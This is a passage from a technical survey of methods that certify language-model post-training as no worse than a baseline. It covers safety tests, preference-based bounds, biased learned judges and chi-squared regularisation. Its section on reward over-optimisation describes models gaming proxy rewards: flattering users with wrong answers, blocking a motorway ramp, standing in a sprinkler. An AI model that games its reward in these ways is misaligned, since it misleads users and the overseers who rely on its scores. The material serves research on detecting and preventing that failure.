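Cai and colleagues also found large differences between methods on Qwen3-8B-Base. GRPO averaged 27.7% on four mathematics benchmarks and 52.4% on four programming benchmarks, while DPPO averaged 39.0% and 53.8%. The best new combination, which limits the sampled token's own contribution to the KL divergence, reached 41.5% and 59.7%. This limit lets rare tokens become much more likely, which may help the model explore, but many small contributions can still add up to a large change.

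### What the guarantee would cover

Even with a tight bound, a guarantee of monotonic improvement would be weaker than a certificate, because the inequality uses exact averages and a developer has only a batch of responses. In Qi and colleagues' stability test, each batch had 64 questions with 8 responses each. The same batch also determined the direction of the step, so an unbiased estimate of the gain would need new responses.

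In *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) account for sampling error by choosing the step size and the number of episodes together, so that each update improves performance with high probability. The guarantee again has an error level like $\delta$, but the speed of training now depends on how much data is collected for each step. They designed the method with physical systems such as robots in mind, where poor performance during training can cause damage.

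As with BSPO, the guarantee covers only the training reward, so the true reward can still fall. Qi and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a learned reward model. Under DPPO, the average reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but later checkpoints did worse than the step-150 checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a separate test that compares models' answers to open-ended requests. Limiting each step did not prevent this, because many small steps can add up to a large change in the policy.

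These methods also compare each new policy with the previous one rather than with the deployed baseline. If every step is an improvement, the final model is better than the initial one, and Papini and colleagues use this to argue that a safe initial policy stays safe. The argument protects users only if training starts from the model they already have. When a developer builds a successor from a newly pretrained model, it usually starts out much worse than the deployed one and may still be worse after thousands of improving steps. To find out, the developer has to test the finished candidate against the baseline.

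## Guarantees built on human preferences and learned judges

A safety test needs a score for every response. A program can score code or mathematics, but for helpfulness and harmlessness developers usually have only people's choices between pairs of responses. Two methods from 2025 work with these choices, using separate data to select a policy and to test it. POSTPI limits the chance of returning a policy that is worse under the true reward, but its experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models. HC-RLHF works on language models, but its guarantee covers the average score from a learned cost model, which may differ from harm as people judge it.

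### From comparisons to a bound

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) introduced POSTPI (Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement). The user supplies a set of comparisons, an initial policy and an error level $\delta$. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy worse than the initial one, measured by a true reward it never sees, is at most $\delta$. This is the no-worse-than-baseline guarantee with a margin of zero.

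Many reward functions could have produced the same comparisons. Brown and Niekum argue in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* that a single best-fitting reward function can't support a rigorous analysis of safety. A Bayesian method instead keeps a distribution over reward functions, giving more weight to those that predict the raters' choices well. The developer can then calculate the candidate's gain over the initial policy under each plausible reward function. The value-at-risk is the gain that the candidate meets or exceeds under all but a share $\delta$ of this distribution. If it is positive, the candidate is better than the initial policy with probability at least $1-\delta$.

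Suppose a candidate differs from the initial policy only in asking a clarifying question more often. In 20 comparisons, raters preferred the question to an immediate answer 14 times. If every preference rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that raters prefer immediate answers in the long run is 3.9%, so the candidate passes at $\delta = 0.05$. With 13 preferences out of 20, the probability would be 9.5% and the candidate would fail.

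This calculation assumes that the candidate asks more questions, which the developer knows only from a limited sample of its behaviour. According to the paper's summary in the Reinforcement Learning Journal's *Cover Pages* (2025), an earlier bound from 2020 accounted only for uncertainty about the reward, while POSTPI's bound also accounts for the limited number of sampled episodes. A simple way to cover both would be to split $\delta$ into 4% for the reward and 1% for the sampling. The candidate in the example would still pass if the sample showed with 99% confidence that it asks more questions.

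POSTPI also uses the value-at-risk as its training objective, which depends on the initial policy. This is meant to increase power, so that the algorithm usually finds an acceptable replacement when the initial policy leaves room for improvement.

Tse and colleagues report that POSTPI reliably met its guarantee in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated control tasks. In a simulation, experimenters can hide the true reward from the algorithm and later use it to count how many returned policies were worse than the baseline. Nobody can do this for a chatbot's helpfulness, because no program computes its true value.

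### What the bound takes for granted

A value-at-risk over reward functions needs a prior distribution, so it gives a Bayesian guarantee. It also needs a formula that connects rewards to choices, and this formula can determine whether an update is judged no worse than the baseline.

Suppose raters prefer the candidate's response 60% of the time on nine prompts in ten, but only 2% of the time on the rest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates give reward differences of +0.41 and −3.89, so the candidate's average reward is 0.024 lower than the baseline's. An older formula, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, gives differences of +0.25 and −2.05, so the candidate's average is 0.023 higher. Both formulas fit the rates exactly, so more comparisons of the same pairs could not show which is right. Comparing three or more responses to each prompt could help, because the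 two formulas then make different predictions.

The reward functions under consideration must also include one that is close to the truth, even for behaviour that the comparisons don't cover. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), which computed 95% lower bounds for several policies in Atari games, reports a clear failure of this kind. In Seaquest, the bounds correctly ranked two policies below two others, but a policy that did nothing received a very high lower bound even though it never scored a point. In another game, the do-nothing policy had a high average under the learned distribution but a low lower bound, so the method did detect the risk there.

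A probable cause in Seaquest is that the comparisons included nothing similar to a policy that never acts, and all the plausible reward functions made the same mistake about it. When the reward functions share a mistake, the distribution is narrow even though the bound is wrong. The same problem could arise with a language model if training taught it to give, for example, very short or evasive answers that no rater had compared with anything.

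*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* does not need a prior. It builds a set of reward functions around the best-fitting one and looks for the policy that does best under the worst member of the set. Its guarantee, too, applies only to policies whose behaviour the data cover. To use such a set for a certificate, the developer has to know how large to make it. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that existing error bounds for learned rewards depend on quantities such as the complexity of the class of reward functions. The developer cannot calculate such a bound without knowing that complexity.

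### A safety test for harmful responses

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, took a more direct approach. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses the Seldonian framework, the name for algorithms that meet the general guarantee Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2019, $\Pr(g(a(D)) \le 0) \ge 1-\delta$. Here $g$ is the average cost of the model's responses minus a threshold $\tau$:

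$$g = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[C(x,y)\big] - \tau$$

A learned model provides the cost $C(x,y)$. Raters choose the more helpful response in each pair and, separately, the more harmful one. The helpfulness judgments train a reward model and the harm judgments train the cost model, both with the Bradley-Terry formula. Separating the two lets the developer maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm.

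The developer then divides the prompts into a selection set and a safety set. Training on the selection set maximises the reward, with the usual KL penalty, under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C] \le \tau, \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ and $\hat{\mathbb{S}}$ are the average and standard deviation of recent costs, $B$ is the batch size, $n_s$ is the number of safety prompts and $t$ is a quantile of Student's distribution. The multipliers 4 and 2, chosen by experiment, inflate the bound because training repeatedly checks the cost on the same data, which makes a candidate look safer than it is.

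Finally, the candidate answers the prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores them. If the upper confidence bound on the average cost, computed with a t-test, is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found", which is safe by definition in the theorem.

The printed algorithm mistakenly compares the cost with zero, instead of the cost minus $\tau$, and the proof contains the same error. The two comparisons are equivalent only when $\tau = 0$. With $\tau = -12$, the printed test would pass any model whose average cost was convincingly below zero, even if that average was above $-12$. Subtracting $\tau$ from each score fixes both the test and the proof.

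The theorem also assumes that the average cost is normally distributed and that users' prompts stay the same after deployment. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful requests may become more common and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

### Results on small language models

The experiments used three open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. One experiment tested the guarantee by running the procedure 30 times on the smallest model, each time with 1,000 resampled training examples, $\tau = 0$ and $\delta = 0.1$. None of the 30 resulting models exceeded the cost limit on a large held-out dataset.

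Zero failures in 30 trials shows only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. That would be just enough to support the promised limit of 10% if the trials were independent, but they drew on the same underlying data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

The safety test also rejected no candidates in these trials, probably because the training limit is pessimistic. At the settings used for the larger runs ($\delta = 0.1$, batches of 128 responses and 4,000 safety prompts), $K$ is about 0.5. Training then pushes the average cost half a standard deviation below the threshold, while the final test requires a gap of only about 0.02 standard deviations. The 30 trials therefore show that the training is cautious, but not how often the test would reject an unsafe candidate.

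A second experiment trained LLaMA3.2-3B on 72,000 examples and kept 4,000 for the safety test. It compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, the 2023 method that HC-RLHF extends. Safe RLHF limits average cost but has no confidence bound or final test. The table shows whether the resulting model met each threshold.

| Threshold $\tau$ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe RLHF | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
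| HC-RLHF | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each entry comes from a single trial, which the paper acknowledges is too few to estimate a failure rate. The table still suggests that a limit without a safety buffer fails first when the threshold is strict.

They also had GPT-4o mini compare responses on 100 new prompts. For harmlessness, the LLaMA model from HC-RLHF won 46 comparisons against the Safe RLHF model, lost 29 and tied 25. If the two models were equally good, a result this favourable would occur about 3% of the time. Against the supervised fine-tuned model that training started from, it won 85 and lost 7. This second comparison is the closest the paper comes to a no-worse-than-baseline test.

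A limit on average cost can hide individual failures, because safe responses offset harmful ones. If 90% of responses have a cost of −10 and 10% have a cost of +20, the average is −7. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) therefore tracks the number of harmful responses, those with a cost above zero, separately from the average. In the HC-RLHF experiments, the cost model still scored about 1 to 3% of responses as harmful.

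### Why the zero point is arbitrary

Counting responses above zero, or requiring the average to be below it, makes sense only if zero means something. In HC-RLHF, it doesn't. As with any Bradley-Terry score, adding a constant to every cost leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so the constant $b(x)$ can even be different for every prompt $x$:

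$$\sigma\Big(\big[C(x,y_1)+b(x)\big]-\big[C(x,y_2)+b(x)\big]\Big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)$$

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and raters compare a complete set of instructions with a partial one. They mark the complete set as more harmful, and the cost model learns to give it a higher cost. But the comparison doesn't show that the partial instructions are also unacceptable, so the model could assign them a cost of +3 or −3 and fit the data equally well.

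Suppose a candidate has an average cost of −6, which meets a threshold of −4. Adding 5 to every score raises the average to −1, and the same candidate fails. The training comparisons cannot show which version is right. Training does fix a zero point, but where it falls depends on factors such as the network's random starting weights, its regularisation and how it generalises from one prompt to another. A candidate could therefore be safe according to one cost model and unsafe according to another trained on the same comparisons.

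The table still allows a fair comparison of HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF, because both used the same cost model and its zero point affected them equally. HC-RLHF met thresholds that Safe RLHF missed. The values of −9 and −12 have no meaning outside that cost model.

Safe RLHF offered a partial remedy by adding training terms that raise the cost of responses labelled harmful and lower the cost of those labelled harmless. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, describing them as artificial inflation of the scores. But the labels tie a cost of zero to a judgment that a response is acceptable. If the cost model learned from these labels alone, using a logistic formula, a cost of zero would mean that raters were equally likely to call the response harmful or harmless.

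The data needed to set an absolute safety threshold exist. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) describes a dataset of 297,000 comparisons in which the preferred response is also labeled for whether it meets safety standards. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) combines comparisons with yes-or-no safety labels for control tasks. A threshold based on such labels depends on the instructions given to raters, so a stricter definition of "harmful" would change it.

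### Testing the difference from the baseline

A developer who wants only a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee doesn't need the zero point. Let the candidate and the baseline both answer each safety prompt, and subtract one cost from the other:

$$D_i = C(x_i, y_i^{\mathrm{new}}) - C(x_i, y_i^{0})$$

The unknown amount $b(x_i)$ appears in both costs and cancels. The candidate passes if

$$\bar D + t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s_D}{\sqrt n} \;\le\; \zeta$$

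where $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the differences. With this change, the theorem limits the probability of adopting a model whose average cost is more than $\zeta$ above the baseline's. Sawarni and colleagues already test a difference of this kind, the new policy's value minus the baseline's, in problems where they can measure the reward.

Using the same prompts for both models matters more here than in an ordinary test. With separate prompts, the amounts $b(x)$ would cancel only on average, and their variation across prompts would add noise unrelated to either model. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 5 cost points, 4,000 prompts give an 80% chance of certifying a candidate that is as harmful as the baseline, with a margin of 0.2 and $\delta = 0.05$.

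The training limit can change in the same way. The developer generates and scores the baseline's responses once, stores the costs, and requires the average difference from them plus $K$ standard deviations to stay below $\zeta$. This adds little computation because the baseline is frozen.

A developer could also limit rare harms relative to the baseline, by capping the share of prompts on which the candidate's cost is at least 2 points higher than the baseline's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 2-point gap means raters would call the candidate's response more harmful about 88% of the time. Because responses vary at random, even two copies of the baseline would differ this much on some prompts, so the developer should measure that share first and use it as the standard.

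Subtracting one model's estimated cost from the other's removes only the errors that affect both equally. If the cost model underestimates the harm of polite but dangerous advice by 3 points, and the candidate gives such advice more often than the baseline, the test is biased towards the candidate. Training against the cost model tends to create this imbalance. HC-RLHF uses new prompts for its safety test, but scores the responses with the same cost model that it optimised against in training.

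### What a biased judge does to a test

An error like this becomes more dangerous as the test gets larger, because more prompts shrink the confidence interval without reducing the judge's bias. Suppose that people would score the candidate 1 point below the baseline on a 100-point scale, but a learned judge overrates the candidate by 2 points, perhaps because its answers are longer. The measured gain is then 1 point on average. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 50 points, the margin is zero and $\delta = 0.05$, the candidate passes about 16% of the time with 1,000 prompts, 35% with 4,000 and 99% with 40,000.

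Some biases are easy to remove. Chittepu and colleagues randomly swapped the order of the two responses, so a judge that favours whichever comes first would favour both models equally. Swapping doesn't remove a preference for a style that one of the models uses more. Agreement between judges doesn't rule out such a bias, because the judges may share it. This could be true of GPT-5 and the judge that Landesberg and Narayan checked against it.

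### Certifying what people prefer

The simplest way to certify that people judge the candidate no worse than the baseline is to collect new judgments on the finished candidate. The developer draws prompts at random from real use, has both models answer, and shows each pair of responses to a rater without saying which model wrote which. A win for the candidate scores 1, a tie one half and a loss 0. The candidate passes if the lower confidence bound on its average score is above one half minus a margin.

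About 620 comparisons give an 80% chance of certifying a candidate that raters prefer 55% of the time. If the candidate is only as good as the baseline and the margin is 2.5 points, the same 80% chance requires about 2,500 comparisons. The calculation uses neither a reward model nor the Bradley-Terry formula.

The certificate then covers the win rate rather than average reward. In the earlier example, raters preferred the candidate in 54% of comparisons, but its average reward under the Bradley-Terry formula was lower because it did so badly on one prompt in ten. A developer who cares about the size of losses should ask raters to score responses or say how much better one is, not just which they prefer.

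The raters also have to represent the people whose judgment matters, and they have to be able to recognize the relevant faults. A rater who can't tell that a drug dose is wrong won't mark the response down for it, and collecting more comparisons from such raters won't reveal the error.

### Correcting machine scores with human labels

Human labels cost much more than machine scores, so a developer may want to use many of the second and a few of the first. Let $m_i$ be the judge's score for the candidate minus its score for the baseline on prompt $i$, and let $h_i$ be the same difference in human scores. The judge scores $N$ prompts, and people score both responses on a separate random sample of $n$ prompts, which the judge also scores. The corrected estimate is

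$$\hat\Delta = \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(h_j - \lambda m_j\big)$$

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. The first term is the judge's estimate, and the second measures its error on prompts where people have also given scores. In the example of the biased judge, with $\lambda = 1$, the first term would be about +1 point and the second about −2, which gives the correct −1. For any fixed weight $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, though a bad judge makes it noisier.

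The reduction in human-scored prompts depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's differences and the human ones. With the best choice of $\lambda$ and a very large $N$, the number of human-scored prompts needed is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$. The table applies this factor to the earlier test that needed 3,900 prompts to detect a 2-point gain.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Prompts that people must score |
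| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,900 |
| 0.3 | 3,500 |
| 0.5 | 2,900 |
| 0.7 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 740 |

Published agreement rates can make the likely saving in human labels look too large. Much of the agreement between judges and people comes from some prompts being easy or hard for every model, and this part disappears when one model's score is subtracted from another's. If three quarters of the variance in both sets of scores comes from the prompt, and the remaining parts correlate at 0.3, then the raw scores correlate at about 0.83. That correlation would save 68% of the labels, but the differences between two models' scores correlate at only 0.3, which saves 9%.

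The correction is valid only if the human-scored prompts are a random sample of the prompts the judge scores. A developer who instead sends people the cases that look suspicious has to reweight them to account for that choice. The judge must also be fixed in advance. If the developer trains it on the same human labels, its errors on those prompts will look smaller than its errors elsewhere. As with any small test set, the human-scored sample may contain none of the rare, serious harms that the judge overlooks.

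Humans must also label responses from the candidate itself, because a correction measured on the baseline or an earlier checkpoint can be out of date after further training against the same judge. A developer who accepts a weaker guarantee can instead use a method like OTROPE, which reuses labels from the old model's responses.

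## When the measured score rises and the real objective does not

When a model trains for long enough against a proxy reward, its score can keep rising while its answers get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. A safety test that uses the same proxy can't detect the problem. This is also the main weakness of certificates from learned cost models. Keeping the new model close to the baseline in chi-squared divergence can restore a guarantee for the true reward, but this usually allows far smaller changes than post-training makes.

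### Why an accurate proxy stops being accurate

Suppose a baseline gives three kinds of answer to a prompt:

| Answer | Share of baseline's answers | True reward | Proxy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest but poor | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Honest and good | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Flattering and wrong | 1% | −1 | 2 |

The proxy and the true reward correlate at 0.83 across the baseline's answers, so a developer who checked the proxy on a sample of those answers would think it was good. But a model trained to maximise the proxy would flatter every user, which would raise its average proxy score from 0.52 to 2 and lower its true reward from 0.49 to −1.

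Ordinary noise does much less damage. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, choosing high-scoring answers raises the true reward half as much as the proxy. The worst cases come from scoring errors that are rare in the baseline's answers and common in the candidate's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues in which true performance began to fall once the KL divergence from the starting model grew too large.

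*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. If the base policy is the baseline, this is exactly a failure of the no-worse guarantee with a margin of zero.

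In one example, a program controls a few of the cars in a traffic simulator. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, which is sensible because faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally. The trained program permanently stops a car on the motorway's entry ramp. Traffic on the motorway no longer has to let anyone merge, so average speed rises, but the drivers stuck on the ramp never arrive.

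### A bound based on closeness to the baseline

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain. Let $Z$ be the true reward and $\tilde Z$ the proxy, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the baseline's responses, where their correlation is $r$. The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the importance weights $w$ over the baseline's responses:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(w-1)^2\big]$$

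The proof has three steps:

1. Consider $\tilde Z - rZ$, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't predict. On the baseline's responses, it has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$.
2. On the candidate's responses, its mean is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(w-1)(\tilde Z - rZ)]$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$.
3. That same mean equals the candidate's proxy gain minus $r$ times its true gain. Rearranging gives the theorem:

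$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Both gains are measured in standard deviations of the baseline's rewards. With $r = 0.6$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the square root is 0.8. A proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least $0.1/0.6$, or about 0.17 standard deviations. A proxy gain of 0.8 or less does not guarantee any improvement.

The proxy gain cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so in this example it must be between 0.8 and 1. A candidate with a higher score must have a larger divergence, so its penalty is also larger.

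In the flattery example, a model that turned every poor answer into a good one and still flattered 1% of the time would have a $\chi^2$ of 0.99 and a proxy gain of 0.95. The bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.49, and the actual gain is 0.95. For the model that always flatters, $\chi^2$ is 99. Its proxy gain of 2.9 is less than the penalty of 5.5, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee of improvement.

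The threshold of 0.8 can't be lowered without knowing more about the true reward. Let $\rho$ be the proxy gain divided by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which is also the correlation between the proxy and the importance weights. The lowest true gain consistent with $r$, $\rho$ and $\chi^2$ is

$$\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\Big(r\rho - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-\rho^2)}\Big)$$

This gives 0.19 instead of 0.17 in the worked example, but it becomes positive at exactly the same point, when $\rho$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

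### Measuring the correlation

The part of the correlation that comes from differences in prompt difficulty is useless for this purpose, because a model can't choose its prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a candidate improves both rewards, yet the bound isn't positive for any policy, because situations vary in ways the policy can't affect.

Centring both rewards, by subtracting the baseline's average on each prompt, solves this problem. The gains and $\chi^2$ stay the same, and the theorem applies with the within-prompt correlation instead of the raw one. In the earlier example, a judge's raw scores correlate with people's at 0.83, and three quarters of the variance comes from the prompt. With the raw correlation, the guarantee requires a proxy gain above $0.57\sqrt{\chi^2}$, but no policy can gain more than $0.5\sqrt{\chi^2}$. After centring, the correlation is only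 0.3, but the guarantee holds for proxy gains above 95% of the maximum. Centring also removes the arbitrary constant that preference data leave in each prompt's scores.

The theorem treats $r$, $\chi^2$ and the proxy gain as known, so it has no error level. To get a certificate, the developer has to estimate all three and split the error level $\delta$ among the estimates. Estimating the correlation $r$ requires trusted labels only for the baseline's responses, so the developer can label one sample and use it for any number of candidates, as long as nobody trains the proxy on those labels. If 1,000 labelled responses give a correlation of 0.6, the lower 95% limit is about 0.57, which raises the threshold in the example from 0.80 to 0.82.

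Estimating $\chi^2$ needs no labels but is less reliable, because a sample can miss the rare responses with very large importance weights.

### How far a model can move

The table shows the smallest correlation at which the bound guarantees any improvement, assuming that proxy scores are normally distributed for each prompt and that the candidate is the exact solution to the usual KL-penalised training objective.

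| KL divergence (nats) | $\chi^2$ | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | Correlation needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 54 | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 3.2 | 0.9998 |

The small reward model in Dai and colleagues' experiment agreed with the experiment's stand-in for human judgment on 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses. If scores are normally distributed, this implies a correlation of about 0.73, enough for a change of about 0.7 nats per response. A change of 5 nats, which is not unusual for a long response, would need a correlation of 0.9998, which no realistic reward model reaches.

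When an update changes the model only slightly, any positive correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true objective is enough for the true objective to improve. Suppose the candidate multiplies each response's probability by $1 + c\tilde Z$, where $\tilde Z$ is the proxy score centred within each prompt and $c$ is small enough to keep every probability positive. Its proxy gain is $c$ and its true gain is exactly $rc$. A small step can therefore be justified even with a weak proxy, but repeating it requires new labels, because the correlation may be lower on the new model's responses.

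### Experiments with a hidden true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on a proxy reward in five settings, then measured the true reward, which training had not used. In the glucose setting, a program doses insulin for simulated patients with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. In the pandemic setting, the program sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits their political consequences. In the gridworld, a small artificial problem, a robot waters tomatoes but can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler.

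The language-model experiments used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Gridworld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
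| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as above | 9.17 |

Training on the proxy alone made the true reward worse in every setting. A penalty on changes to the action probabilities prevented this but didn't reliably improve on the base policy. The glucose results show why, because a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time has nearly the same action probabilities as the base policy but leads to dangerous glucose levels over many doses. The last method in the table penalises differences in how often the two policies reach each combination of situation and action,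 so it accounts for this drift.

The two kinds of $\chi^2$ penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, but they differ for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for tasks with many steps, no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in general.

In the language-model setting, $\chi^2$ had only a slightly higher median win rate than KL, but its results were more consistent across runs. GPT-4o mini compared each trained model with the base model. The $\chi^2$ models won 52% to 54% of comparisons in all five runs. The KL models had a median win rate of 51.5%, and one of them won only 12%.

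The results in the table use the best penalty weight for each method, chosen by looking at the true reward, which a developer couldn't do. The results are good evidence that a well-tuned $\chi^2$ penalty reduces reward hacking, but they don't show how often the bound certifies a candidate. The large reward model is also an imperfect stand-in. The researchers didn't train a language model on it directly because they found that it could be hacked too.

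### Chi-squared preference optimisation

The correlated-proxy bound checks a candidate after training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the $\chi^2$ penalty into training on human comparisons and proves a guarantee for the trained model. Its method, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

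DPO treats $\beta \log z$ as the reward of a response, where $z$ is the new model's probability of that response divided by the reference model's. χPO uses $\beta(z + \log z)$ instead. This is equivalent to penalising both the $\chi^2$ and KL divergences, and it limits how much more likely a response can become. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal KL-penalised policy can make a response up to $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times more likely, while the limit under χPO is roughly 20 times.

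A KL penalty alone is too weak because it grows slowly with this ratio. If the reference model gives a certain response once in a million tries and the new model gives it 1% of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but $\chi^2$ is 100. The $\chi^2$ value also limits the reward model's error in a way that KL divergence does not. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is $\epsilon$, its average error on the new model's responses is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, here about ten times $\epsilon$.

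Huang and colleagues measure coverage with the coefficient

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = 1 + \chi^2$$

where the average is also over prompts. It is 1 for the reference model and large for a policy that often gives responses the reference model rarely gives. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and a suitable $\beta$, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

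$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is any policy the developer wants to compete with, $R$ is the largest reward, $V$ limits the rewards that the policies imply, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the training could return, and $n$ is the number of comparisons. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant.

χPO therefore competes with every policy that the reference model's responses cover well. It makes no useful promise about matching a brilliant policy whose answers the data don't contain. For DPO, by contrast, the error depends on the worst-covered policy that training could return, even if the developer only wants to match a well-covered one.

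The reference model is one of the policies that χPO is compared with. Setting $\pi^* = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ makes the coefficient 1 and guarantees a true reward no worse than the baseline's, up to a margin that shrinks as the data grow. But the margin is enormous for real models. A one-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible parameter settings, so with $R = 1$, $V = 2$ and the omitted constant equal to 1, a margin of 0.1 would take about 240 trillion comparisons.

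An example from the paper shows the difference between the two penalties. The reference model gives a safe response half the time, each of two unusual responses once in 2,000 tries, and a worthless response the rest of the time. The safe response is worth 0.5, one unusual response is worth 1, and the other is worth 0. The reward model has to learn which unusual response is better from comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither unusual response appears in the data, and the reward model may then rank them wrongly.

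At $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal KL-penalised policy gives the worthless unusual response 96% of the time, and its true reward falls from 0.25 to 0.02. The χPO policy, using the same mistaken reward model, gives that response 0.5% of the time and the safe one 99% of the time, so its true reward rises to 0.50. A stronger KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ would also have raised the true reward here, to 0.43, but Huang and colleagues give a more complex construction in which DPO fails at every $\beta$.

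They also trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a fixed set of alternatives. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
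| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

With the standard settings of $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass, the two methods did about equally well. χPO was much better when the penalty was weak or training went on too long. It still lost more than eight points between the first and fourth passes at $\beta = 0.05$, so it reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it.

The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer the same kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, where people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

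Later work also finds that KL is the weaker penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) proves that KL is strictly worse than $\chi^2$ in the worst case, but reports only a small difference when the policies stay close to the reference model. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) attributes over-optimisation under a KL penalty to sparse data, which force the reward model to extrapolate to unfamiliar responses.

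### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL limit can fail completely if the proxy sometimes makes enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when a proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, policies can have arbitrarily high average scores with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

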